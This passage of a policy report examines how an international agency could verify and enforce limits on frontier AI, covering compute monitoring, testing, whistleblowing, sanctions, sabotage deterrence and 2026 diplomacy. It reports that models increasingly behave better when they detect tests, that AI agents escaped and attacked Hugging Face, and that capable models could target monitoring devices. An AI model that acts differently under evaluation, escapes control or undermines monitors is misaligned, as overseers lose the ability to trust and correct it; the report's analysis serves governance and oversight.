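Koopmanschap and Barten expect better chips and new training methods to let developers do the same work at smaller sites, or spread it across several. Chip tracking could still help if the agency had followed the chips from the factory. It would not cover ordinary home computers, and Shavit thinks monitoring these would be ethically unacceptable. He would accept missing small training runs and concentrate on the largest, where dangerous new abilities are most likely to appear first.

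Developers can also make a model much more capable after its main training run. The MIRI draft limits this later training to 10²³ FLOP. A developer could reach that limit in 90 days with about 32 chips drawing 45 kilowatts, an operation too small for anyone to detect from outside. The agency would therefore need records from the companies that hold the most capable models, and it would have to retest those models as they changed.

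Nobody can recall published weights, so the agency would have to test an open model before publication to have any chance of preventing harm. The tests would have to cover what the model can already do and what it might do after other people modify it.

### What tests of models can establish

Testers look for dangerous abilities by asking a model questions or giving it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed under other conditions. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to the wording of a test can change the result considerably, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. In 2024 the UK institute said that its tests could not certify a model as safe.

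Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, 100 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. Testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Even a much lower rate could matter, since a model that fails once in 100,000 uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it a million times a day.

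These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report found that models increasingly distinguish between the two. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, thousands of good results may be weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Researchers hope to solve this by examining a model's internal workings, but they cannot yet do so reliably enough to certify a large model.

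For enforcement, a bad test result is therefore much more useful than a good one. If a model breaks into a well-protected network, an agency has solid grounds for restricting it, but if the model fails, the agency has much weaker grounds for promising the public that it is safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), a declaration by an international group of scientists, says that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. It asks developers of the most capable models to provide a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe.

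In the White House accord, companies agreed to appoint outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These auditors will face the same limits. An auditor can at least confirm, by comparing hashes, that the model a company releases is the one it tested.

### Learning from people

Employees can report things that sensors can't detect, such as an order to hide a training run. Baker and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, and they expect governments to also use their own intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology and could begin immediately.

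How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation. If each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it, the agency has an 87% chance of hearing about it when 100 people know, but only an 18% chance when ten do. These figures assume that people decide independently. In a country that imprisons informers, all 100 might stay silent, although a single defector did reveal the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

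Interviews can also produce false accusations, and lie detectors are unreliable and easy to abuse. Tips are therefore most useful for deciding where to inspect.

### The sceptics' case and the time needed

Sceptics can point out that the methods that work now mostly find large sites that nobody is hiding, while methods for detecting secret training have succeeded only in simulations or on single chips. A government that is ahead in AI might lose its lead by relying on these methods. The rewards for cheating could also be enormous, so rivals might put far more effort into deceiving inspectors than researchers have put into testing the methods.

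Baker and colleagues partly agree. They think a government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. But they found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, and they argue that several independent methods would be much harder to defeat than one. If three methods each have a 70% chance of detecting a violation, there is a 97% chance that at least one will detect it. This holds only if the methods fail independently, and a government that controls the building, the staff and the power supply might defeat all three.

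An agency can be useful without catching every violation. If it had a 20% chance each week of detecting a large training run, it would detect about 94% of 13-week runs before they ended. Quicker detection can also make secret racing less attractive, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

One crude method already works, because inspectors can easily tell whether a large data centre is switched off. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an online survey by a writer who says he is not an expert, concludes that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. That would also shut down the AI services that hospitals and businesses use. Better verification tools would let those services continue, making an agreement much cheaper and therefore easier to accept.

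There are few estimates of how long the tools would take to build. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their recording device in a few months. A version that two hostile governments would trust would take much longer, since each would want to test it by attacking it, inspect the factory that made it and install it at dozens of sites. Security features inside chips would probably take longest, because companies would have to design new chips and replace millions of old ones. Harack and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk, although they expect severe political difficulties with detailed rules for AI in weapons.

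Waiting could make verification harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) list several methods that will be ready in time only if research begins early. They also warn that tools that resist highly capable AI may be very difficult to build. An agency's monitoring devices would be an obvious target for a model better at hacking than Astra.

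## How an agency could enforce its rules and who would control it

Once an agency finds an illegal training run, someone must decide that the evidence is good enough, order the developer to stop and enforce the order. Anyone with that much power over a valuable industry could misuse it.

### From a finding to a penalty

Suppose the agency's power meters raise an alarm at a data centre belonging to Delta, the invented company from the earlier example. If one data centre in 1,000 is breaking the rules, the detection and false-alarm rates from the earlier simulations (87% and 0.1%) give an average of 0.87 true alarms and about one false alarm a day across 1,000 sites. Each alarm therefore has only about a 47% chance of being true, which justifies a visit but not a penalty.

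Inspectors would then visit Delta, copy its records and write down what they found. Delta and its government would get a fixed period to answer. This right of reply would protect Delta if it had done nothing wrong, for example if it had only been modelling the weather.

Replying to an accusation is harder if the evidence came from a member state's spies and that state wants to keep it secret. The United Nations had this problem with its list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda. In 2001 the Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and governments froze his assets without showing him the evidence. The EU's highest court annulled the EU's measures against him in 2008 because he never had a chance to answer the case. The Security Council created an independent ombudsperson in 2009 to review such listings, and took Kadi off the list in 2012. An AI agency that relied on secret evidence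 could lose in national courts for the same reason.

At the IAEA, inspectors report the facts, but the governments on its board decide whether a rule was broken, so a government can vote that an ally did nothing wrong. If an AI agency's technical staff made that decision instead, and governments voted only on the penalty, a government protecting an ally would have to defend letting a known violation go unpunished.

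The order to stop would normally go to Delta's government, because a treaty binds the states that join it and Delta is not a state. The agency would have no police to send to the data centre and no court that could seize Delta's money. The European Commission can fine companies directly only because EU countries have agreed to enforce its decisions. An AI treaty could similarly require members to make the agency's orders binding in their own courts, but those courts would still depend on national police.

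An agency could also enforce its rules through contracts. A company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters must sign a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which can fine it for breaches. Developers could likewise have to accept the agency's orders as a condition of buying advanced chips. They would then have a reason to obey as long as they wanted more chips.

If Delta's government ignores the order, the case becomes a dispute with that government. Some governments will fail to act because they lack trained staff or a suitable law, and the agency could help them. The agency would need other members to put pressure on a government that is deliberately protecting Delta.

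### Putting pressure on a government

The table gives rough judgements, since nobody has used most of these measures to enforce an AI agreement.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Cost to those who use it | Likely effect on a powerful state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Days | Small, unless it reveals secrets | Slight, unless voters or investors react |
| Loss of certification | Months | Small | Slight, unless trade penalties follow |
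| Loss of market access | Weeks to months | Businesses lose products they use | Considerable if its developers have many foreign customers |
| Denial of chips | Months to years | Chipmakers lose sales | Hardly any on the United States, more on China |
| Wider sanctions | Months to years | Lost trade and possible retaliation | Uncertain |
| Sabotage or force | Hours to weeks | Risk of war | Probably a delay, perhaps followed by retaliation |

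Denying chips would hinder only Delta's next training run. Restricting market access works faster, and other countries can do it to an American developer without America's consent. The group of countries that LaForge and Orr propose could include the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, according to PYMNTS. The group would require developers to test models before release and submit to independent audits.

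Penalties also cost the countries that impose them, so each country would prefer to leave the job to others. Suppose 20 countries would each lose $500 million by banning a developer's products, and each would gain $2 billion in safety if the developer gave in. Together they would lose $10 billion and gain $40 billion. But if a ban by any 15 of them would make the developer give in, one country could stay out, save its $500 million and still enjoy the benefit. If six countries stay out, the ban fails. A treaty can reduce the temptation to stay out by making penalties automatic, although a government can still neglect to enforce them at its own border.

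### The Security Council veto

The UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. Either decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no vote against it from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Any of these five permanent members can veto sanctions even when it is the accused. The United States and China, which have the leading frontier developers, could therefore protect those developers from any penalty that needed the Council's approval. They could also protect an ally's developers, as Russia used its veto to protect Syria.

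Lawyers have found one way to stop vetoes from blocking sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the UN lifted its sanctions, but any of the main parties could complain that Iran had seriously broken its promises. The Security Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, they returned automatically, so a veto could only help to restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions.

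An AI treaty could use the same device, or it could avoid the Security Council by listing trade penalties that members would impose themselves. The United States cannot veto other countries' decisions to close their own markets. Neither method would enable anyone to force a nuclear-armed state to shut down a data centre, so abolishing the veto would achieve less than the veto's critics hope.

### Deterrence by sabotage

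Some writers expect rival governments to enforce limits on AI by threatening each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

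The threats would form an "escalation ladder". A government would begin with limited, covert interference and move to open, more damaging attacks only if its rival carried on, which would give the rival several chances to back down. Hendrycks's example of a red line, an act that should provoke a response, is running thousands of AI systems that do AI research without people. The threat of sabotage would also give each side leverage to demand inspections.

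MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares this plan with seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds serious faults. AI takes over research gradually, so foreign spies would struggle to tell when a laboratory had crossed the line. The plan is also partly circular, because a government would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would have to make the threat to get them. Sabotage would probably only delay a project, and a state that expected to dominate the world might accept a delay. Its rival would then have to threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI, which would make war more likely. MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders could see a violation.

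Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that MAIM requires both countries to be ready to strike first, on poor information, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, he recommends that the two countries promise not to attack each other's projects. He also wants them to protect their data centres and essential services well enough to survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend making the AI industry more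 resilient.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think present AI projects are easy to disrupt, because the data centres are huge and security at most laboratories is lax.

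That last advantage may disappear as security improves. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks and become dangerously unstable. OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on better security since their agents broke out. A government that wanted rivals to be able to disrupt its AI projects would have to leave some weaknesses in place, which criminals could also use to steal a model.

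In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney tries to estimate whether such threats would work if the United States were ahead. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70%, the chance that it would then attack at 60%, and the chance that the United States would back down at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the standoff would slow AI by at least six months. If each guess were 10 points higher, the result would be 39%, and if each were 10 points lower, 15%. The three chances are also connected, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

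An agency could make this standoff safer by giving both sides information they trust, but its reports could also provoke an attack. A government that bombed a data centre because of a single alarm like the one at Delta would be wrong more than half the time.

### Votes, money and staff

Whoever controls the agency's votes would decide whether it enforces its rules. LawAI lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the open questions about any new AI institution. Consensus makes it easy to block a justified penalty. If each of 30 members independently had a 95% chance of supporting one, the chance that all 30 would support it is only 21%. Under a simple majority, countries with no frontier developers could impose expensive rules on the few countries that have them.

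Other institutions have tried compromises. The most important decisions at the International Monetary Fund need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them alone. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the developed countries voting and most of the developing ones. An AI agency could require a majority of countries with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. It could also make inspections hard to block and shutdowns hard to order, because a mistaken inspection does much less damage than a mistaken shutdown.

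Control over appointments can matter as much as votes on penalties. The World Trade Organization appoints its appeal judges by consensus, so the United States could block new appointments on its own, and it did. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. For years afterwards, a government that lost a trade dispute could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

A powerful member can also remove an official it dislikes. In April 2002 the United States persuaded other members of the OPCW to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The American government, which paid 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said it wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the organisation, which would have meant inspections there. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to the job.

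The agency would be less vulnerable to such pressure if states funded it through a fixed levy on computing instead of yearly payments from governments. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's $895 billion of computing commitments would raise $895 million over the life of the contracts, more than four times what the IAEA spends on safeguards in a year. The law would have to set the rate in advance so a company could not threaten to withhold money after a bad inspection.

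Staffing is a harder problem, because many of the people best qualified to inspect a frontier developer work for one. An inspector who owns shares in a developer, or hopes to return to it, has a reason to be lenient. If enough inspectors are in that position, the agency may be "captured", meaning that it serves the companies it is supposed to control. The agency could make inspectors sell their shares and wait two years after leaving before they join a developer. The stricter these rules are, the fewer experts will apply, so the agency would probably have to pay inspectors during the waiting period.

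Inspectors may also be loyal to their own government. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN commission that searched Iraq for weapons borrowed most of its inspectors from national governments. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. That December, the UN replaced the commission with one that hired its inspectors as UN employees. Chinese and American AI developers would reasonably fear similar spying by inspectors from the other country.

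Even honest recruitment leaves some risk of leaks. If 200 inspectors could copy a model's design, and each had a 0.1% chance a year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 18%. If only 20 could copy it, it would be about 2%. The agency should therefore let most inspectors see test results and chip records but not the model itself.

### The libertarian objection

Marcus and Reuel's 2023 proposal for an international AI agency included work on misinformation and how governments might penalise people who spread it. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warns that a ruler could use such a body to silence critics. The government would impose the penalty, but it could claim that neutral international experts had found the critic's statements false. The article argues more broadly that experts with power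 will eventually abuse it.

This objection remains strong even if the founders are honest and the treaty never mentions misinformation. To find hidden training runs, the agency must know who owns large amounts of compute and roughly what they do with it. To stop those runs, somebody must be able to switch the machines off. Later officials will inherit these powers and may define safety more broadly. China's 2023 rules already require generative AI output to uphold "core socialist values", and China would have a vote in any agency that included the main AI powers.

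A global rule also removes two protections that people have against bad national rules. They can move to another country, and they can see whether other countries do better without the rule. If one country wrongly bans a model that would have cured a disease, another country can use the model and show that the ban was a mistake, but under a global ban nobody may ever find out.

Supporters of an agency usually answer that its mandate should be narrow. Reason Foundation itself says the IAEA's goals are more limited and easier to measure than those of Marcus and Reuel's plan. An agency that inspected the largest training runs would have no reason to read anyone's chatbot conversations. By contrast, Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight* calls for a UN agency that would promote safe and peaceful AI, protect human rights and help decide which AI products may go on sale, a mandate that officials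 could use to justify almost any restriction.

A mandate based on compute would widen over time unless the treaty limited it. If efficiency triples every year, as assumed earlier, a training run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would ten years from now need about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which one of today's chips could perform in seven weeks. To keep preventing the same capability, the agency would have to monitor almost everyone who owned such a chip. The treaty could forbid the agency to lower the compute limit below a certain point without a new agreement, but the agency might then be unable to control the danger.

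As another safeguard, an independent court could cancel orders that went beyond the agency's mandate. Companies and individuals, as well as governments, could bring cases. Small developers would need this right because expensive safety rules can protect established companies from smaller competitors. The agency could reduce that problem by basing its testing fees on each developer's revenue.

If the agency published its findings, outsiders could check whether it treated similar companies alike. It would have to leave out details that could help a hacker, but officials could use that exception to hide their mistakes. A court with access to the full findings could decide whether the omissions were justified.

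Finally, the agency's powers could expire after a fixed period, for example five years, unless members voted to renew them. Expiry clauses do not always take effect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to last 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Renewal votes would also give opponents regular chances to end a useful agency, and a developer might postpone a forbidden project until the rules lapsed. It would be safer to let only the most dangerous powers expire, such as the power to order shutdowns, and keep the inspections.

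### Speed and due process

Courts take time, and the American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows what can happen without them. Anthropic received the order on 12 June, three days after it launched Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a way around the safeguards. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that both Amazon and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns.

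The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Department used its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often used this power for chips, but never this broadly. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, and some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out. Nobody has proved this, but the government cannot easily disprove it while keeping its reasons secret. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

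The department withdrew the order after 18 days. Suppose Anthropic had instead appealed to an international court, and the appeal had taken six months, until mid-December. In the meantime, OpenAI released Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, and Google released four frontier models in about five weeks. If Anthropic's models had stayed offline until the ruling, they would have lost much of their commercial value even if the company won. But if a company could keep selling its models during an appeal, an order against a dangerous model would not protect anyone until the court ruled.

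One solution is to demand more evidence for longer orders, so that a brief emergency order could be reasonable even when the evidence is far too weak to justify a long one. Suppose a dangerous model would do $500 billion of harm, and a two-week halt costs society $500 million. The halt is worthwhile if its chance of preventing the harm is more than 0.1%. If a six-month halt costs $10 billion, that chance must be above 2%.

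However, a 0.1% suspicion is easy to find, and an agency that acted on every one might halt most new frontier models. Two weeks could also decide a close race between developers, so a government might invent a suspicion to help its own. The rules could require the agency to give written reasons within two days and get a judge's approval to extend the order beyond two weeks. Fast rulings have a precedent at the Olympic Games, where a special panel of arbitrators normally decides disputes within 24 hours because a ruling after the event would often be useless. AI cases would be more technical, so the court would need its own experts who are allowed to see secret evidence.

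Having to compensate developers for mistaken orders would discourage the agency from issuing careless ones. If a halted model earned a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, 18 days offline would cost its developer about $330 million in sales. An agency that had to pay that alone would become afraid to act, so member states would have to guarantee at least part of it.

### Too weak or too strong

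A weak agency is much easier to create. In November 2026 Canada joined a French-led declaration on AI safety, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also endorsed. The signatories promised to work on a common way of managing risk and to share warnings about serious incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who supports the declaration's aims but says it will never work without regulators to follow up. Shared warnings could still prevent some accidents among companies that want to avoid them, but would do nothing about Delta.

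An agency able to stop Delta against its government's wishes would need something close to an army, or member states willing to use theirs. Few people would trust an international body with that much power. The voting rules and courts that restrained it would also slow it down in an emergency.

Between these extremes, an agency could have strong powers to enter laboratories and publish what it found, but could stop them only briefly. Governments would decide on any longer or harsher measures. A mistake by the agency would cost a developer some weeks of sales. But if the United States or China chose to protect a developer, the agency could only make this public.

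How much more power the agency should have depends on what kind of accident one fears. If the worst likely accident is a cyberattack that costs $10 billion, it makes sense to risk making the agency too weak, because governments can repair much of the damage and strengthen the rules afterwards. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone will accept a greater risk that the agency abuses its power, because there may not be a second chance. But an agency that could shut down every other AI project could also decide who was allowed to build superintelligence.

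## Whether governments would agree to an agency

An agency would have only the powers that governments chose to give it. In 2026 many governments asked for international oversight of frontier AI. The United States and China, which have the leading developers, agreed to talks with each other but not to inspections.

### What each group of states would gain and lose

The United States has the most to lose from common limits because it is ahead. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said in November, using his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", its name for AI (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says American developers must keep their lead because they are the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were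 American, and a longer lead would not have stopped them. The United States could gain a right to inspect Chinese laboratories in return for accepting limits.

China would gain from limits that stopped the United States from pulling further ahead. But it would have to admit foreigners to sensitive sites, and its companies might have to stop publishing the weights of their best models. It also has reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold it back. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Trump administration tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

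Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make chips, memory or machinery that frontier developers need. They could refuse to sell to buyers that don't accept inspection, but they would lose some sales, and all four rely on American military support. Their power over China may also shrink. Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy because it is developing its own, though he thinks China is years behind.

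The European Union already regulates frontier models. An agency with similar rules could reach foreign laboratories that EU law cannot, and European companies could no longer complain that only they face strict rules. But a tight limit on compute might stop European companies from ever catching up. President Emmanuel Macron told the UN in September that France intends to take part in the frontier race, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

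States without frontier developers would gain some protection from accidents they cannot prevent, and perhaps a vote on the rules. They mainly fear being excluded from the technology. At a summit in Barbados in November, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These governments would have little reason to support an agency that only restricted AI, especially if they thought it would make American and Chinese dominance permanent.

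### What governments promised in 2026

In February 2026 the White House rejected global governance of AI. That month, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and a related UN dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. The panel's main job is to write an annual report, so a body that inspected American companies would face much stronger opposition.

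The Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI followed on 21 September. Twenty countries and the European Commission supported it, according to the official list on the Finnish president's website. The list has 22 names, but one is the Commission's president and two are Finland's president and prime minister. Press reports give higher counts. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) gives 22 countries, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (2026) gives 21 plus the Commission.

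The signatories want companies to adopt "mandatory" testing before release, but they did not promise to pass laws requiring it. According to InfoCom, the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would personally like a body similar to the IAEA within the UN. He left its form open so that leaders who distrust the UN could still join, and he hopes the United States and China eventually will.

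Two days later, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. It was a discussion and bound nobody.

The United States and China made separate arrangements. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led a first round of talks on AI in September. Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported.

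The governments scheduled their next session for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists questions for the session, including what counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly a government must report one, and what happens if it fails to. If the session went ahead, answers to these questions would be better evidence of progress than another promise to keep talking.

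When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails", but Trump said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent announced a clearer understanding that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither explained how anyone would check the other's compliance.

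Seven companies, including France's Mistral, joined the French-led declaration of 9 November. Libnanews (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks, have ways of interrupting their models, and publish test results that are not sensitive. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

In Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so he will not be in office to press them after that (Cyprus Mail, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026).

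Two days after his request, a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by only 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. The draft warns against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI, and it excludes military uses, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the United States and the EU objected to the draft. The full General Assembly, which has a meeting set for 15 December, must still vote on it. If it passes, it will only be a recommendation.

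| Event | What somebody promised to do | What remains a recommendation or undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the UN panel, 12 February | The panel will report every year | Any response to its reports |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, 21 September | Nothing | Testing, shared incident reports and a possible institution |
| US-China summit, September | Set up a warning channel and hold talks | Which incidents to report, and how fast |
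| Paris declaration, 9 November | Companies will disclose known risks and be able to interrupt models | Deadlines and penalties |
| Trump-Xi meeting, 19 November | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | The "guardrails", and any way to check compliance |
| Guterres's request, 23 November | Nothing | A framework with independent oversight within a year |
| UN committee vote, 25 November | Nothing | A UN role in discussing civilian AI, and wider access to it |

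None of these promises gives a foreign inspector the right to enter a laboratory.

### A US-China agreement first

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, and two governments can negotiate faster than 193. The main obstacle is that a government has little reason to stop a race it expects to win.

Suppose winning is worth 100 points and losing is worth nothing. Both governments think that the United States has a 70% chance of winning and that a race has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. An agreement would cut the chance of disaster to 2% and divide the benefits equally.

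| | Value of racing | Value of an equal agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.90 × 70 = 63 | 0.98 × 50 = 49 |
| China | 0.90 × 30 = 27 | 0.98 × 50 = 49 |

China would accept this agreement, but the United States would refuse it. The United States would prefer the agreement to racing only if it thought the chance of disaster in a race was above 30%. If the agreement instead gave the United States 68% of the benefits, the United States would get about 67 points and China about 31, so both would do better than by racing.

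A fixed ceiling on AI capability lets the country that is behind catch up with the leader. If both countries slow down in proportion, the leader keeps much of its advantage, so its government may find that easier to accept. However, a proportional slowdown would be harder to check than a ceiling, because inspectors would have to measure how much research each side was doing.

Overconfidence could prevent any deal. If each government thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would demand more than 64% of the benefits, and no division could satisfy both. Inspections might correct these beliefs by showing each side how advanced the other was, but they could also show the leader that its rival was further behind than expected, which would make the leader less willing to compromise.

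For the United States and China to agree to an agency, American leaders would need to believe either that the danger was much greater than they now think or that an agreement could protect their lead. China would need to open laboratories it now keeps secret. Both countries would need monitoring equipment that neither could secretly control. According to Frudd, Trump says he wants "moderate regulations" with China, but not if they destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

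A bilateral agreement could still lead to an agency. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, created a joint body through which each country inspects the other's nuclear sites. They brought in the IAEA the same year. But neither country had a bomb, and both had recently replaced military governments with elected ones. The United States and China are on much worse terms with each other and have much more to hide.

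The two countries could start by warning each other about accidents, because a warning that AI agents have escaped helps the country that receives it without revealing how to build a better model. The channel they agreed on in September could lead them to share evidence regularly, but it could also remain unused.

### A coalition that controls access to its markets

A coalition like the one LaForge and Orr propose could act without waiting for either power, and a company could accept the coalition's inspectors even if its government had not joined a treaty. Companies that already want common standards might welcome the requirement if it also applied to their rivals.

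American retaliation is the most likely reason the coalition would fail. In the earlier example, each member gained $2 billion in safety and lost $500 million by banning a developer's products, so the threat of an American tariff costing it more than $1.5 billion would be enough to make it leave. The United States could also restrict the chips and AI services that members need. Its November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics. The target was China, but the rule shows how much the United States could hurt a country that challenged its companies.

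Members could reduce this pressure by sharing the losses. If a US tariff cost one of 20 members $6 billion, compensation would cost each member $300 million, and every member would still be $1.2 billion better off than without the agreement. A 2023 EU law allows the bloc to retaliate jointly when a foreign government tries to coerce one member state. Sharing losses would help much less if the United States punished all 20 countries at once.

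The coalition is also far from ready. Of the members that LaForge and Orr suggest, only the EU joined the September call, through the Commission. Eight of the EU's 27 national governments signed it. France and Italy did not, although France later led the Paris declaration. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that countries might monitor models in different ways.

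The United States could also forbid its companies to admit foreign inspectors. They would then have to choose between breaking American law and losing their customers abroad. Chinese developers that sell mainly at home would lose little if they were shut out of foreign markets, and anyone in the coalition could still download published Chinese model weights.

For this route to work, several of the missing large economies would have to join and agree in advance to share the cost of retaliation. They would also have to apply the same tests to their own developers, or the United States could reasonably call the scheme protectionist. Even a smaller coalition could test inspection methods that the United States and China might later accept.

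### A universal treaty

If every country joined a treaty, developers could not escape it by moving abroad. States without frontier developers would have a voice in the rules, and a penalty would look less like one bloc punishing another. But a large majority of countries can adopt a treaty that the most important ones ignore. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

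Negotiators can make an AI treaty take effect only after certain states have ratified it, so that other countries don't restrain themselves alone. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China. Neither has ratified it, so it has never taken effect. A similar condition in an AI treaty would allow either country to block it indefinitely.

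American law adds another obstacle. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can abandon them more easily than a treaty. China would have to consider whether an American promise would last beyond the next election.

The two UN votes of 2026 suggest that the negotiations would be difficult. Almost every government that voted in February supported a panel to study AI, but in November they divided sharply over a non-binding Russian resolution. The November vote shows that a majority of developing countries and a few large powers could not write a text that the EU and the United States would accept, but it does not measure support for an inspection agency, because the resolution was mostly about other issues.

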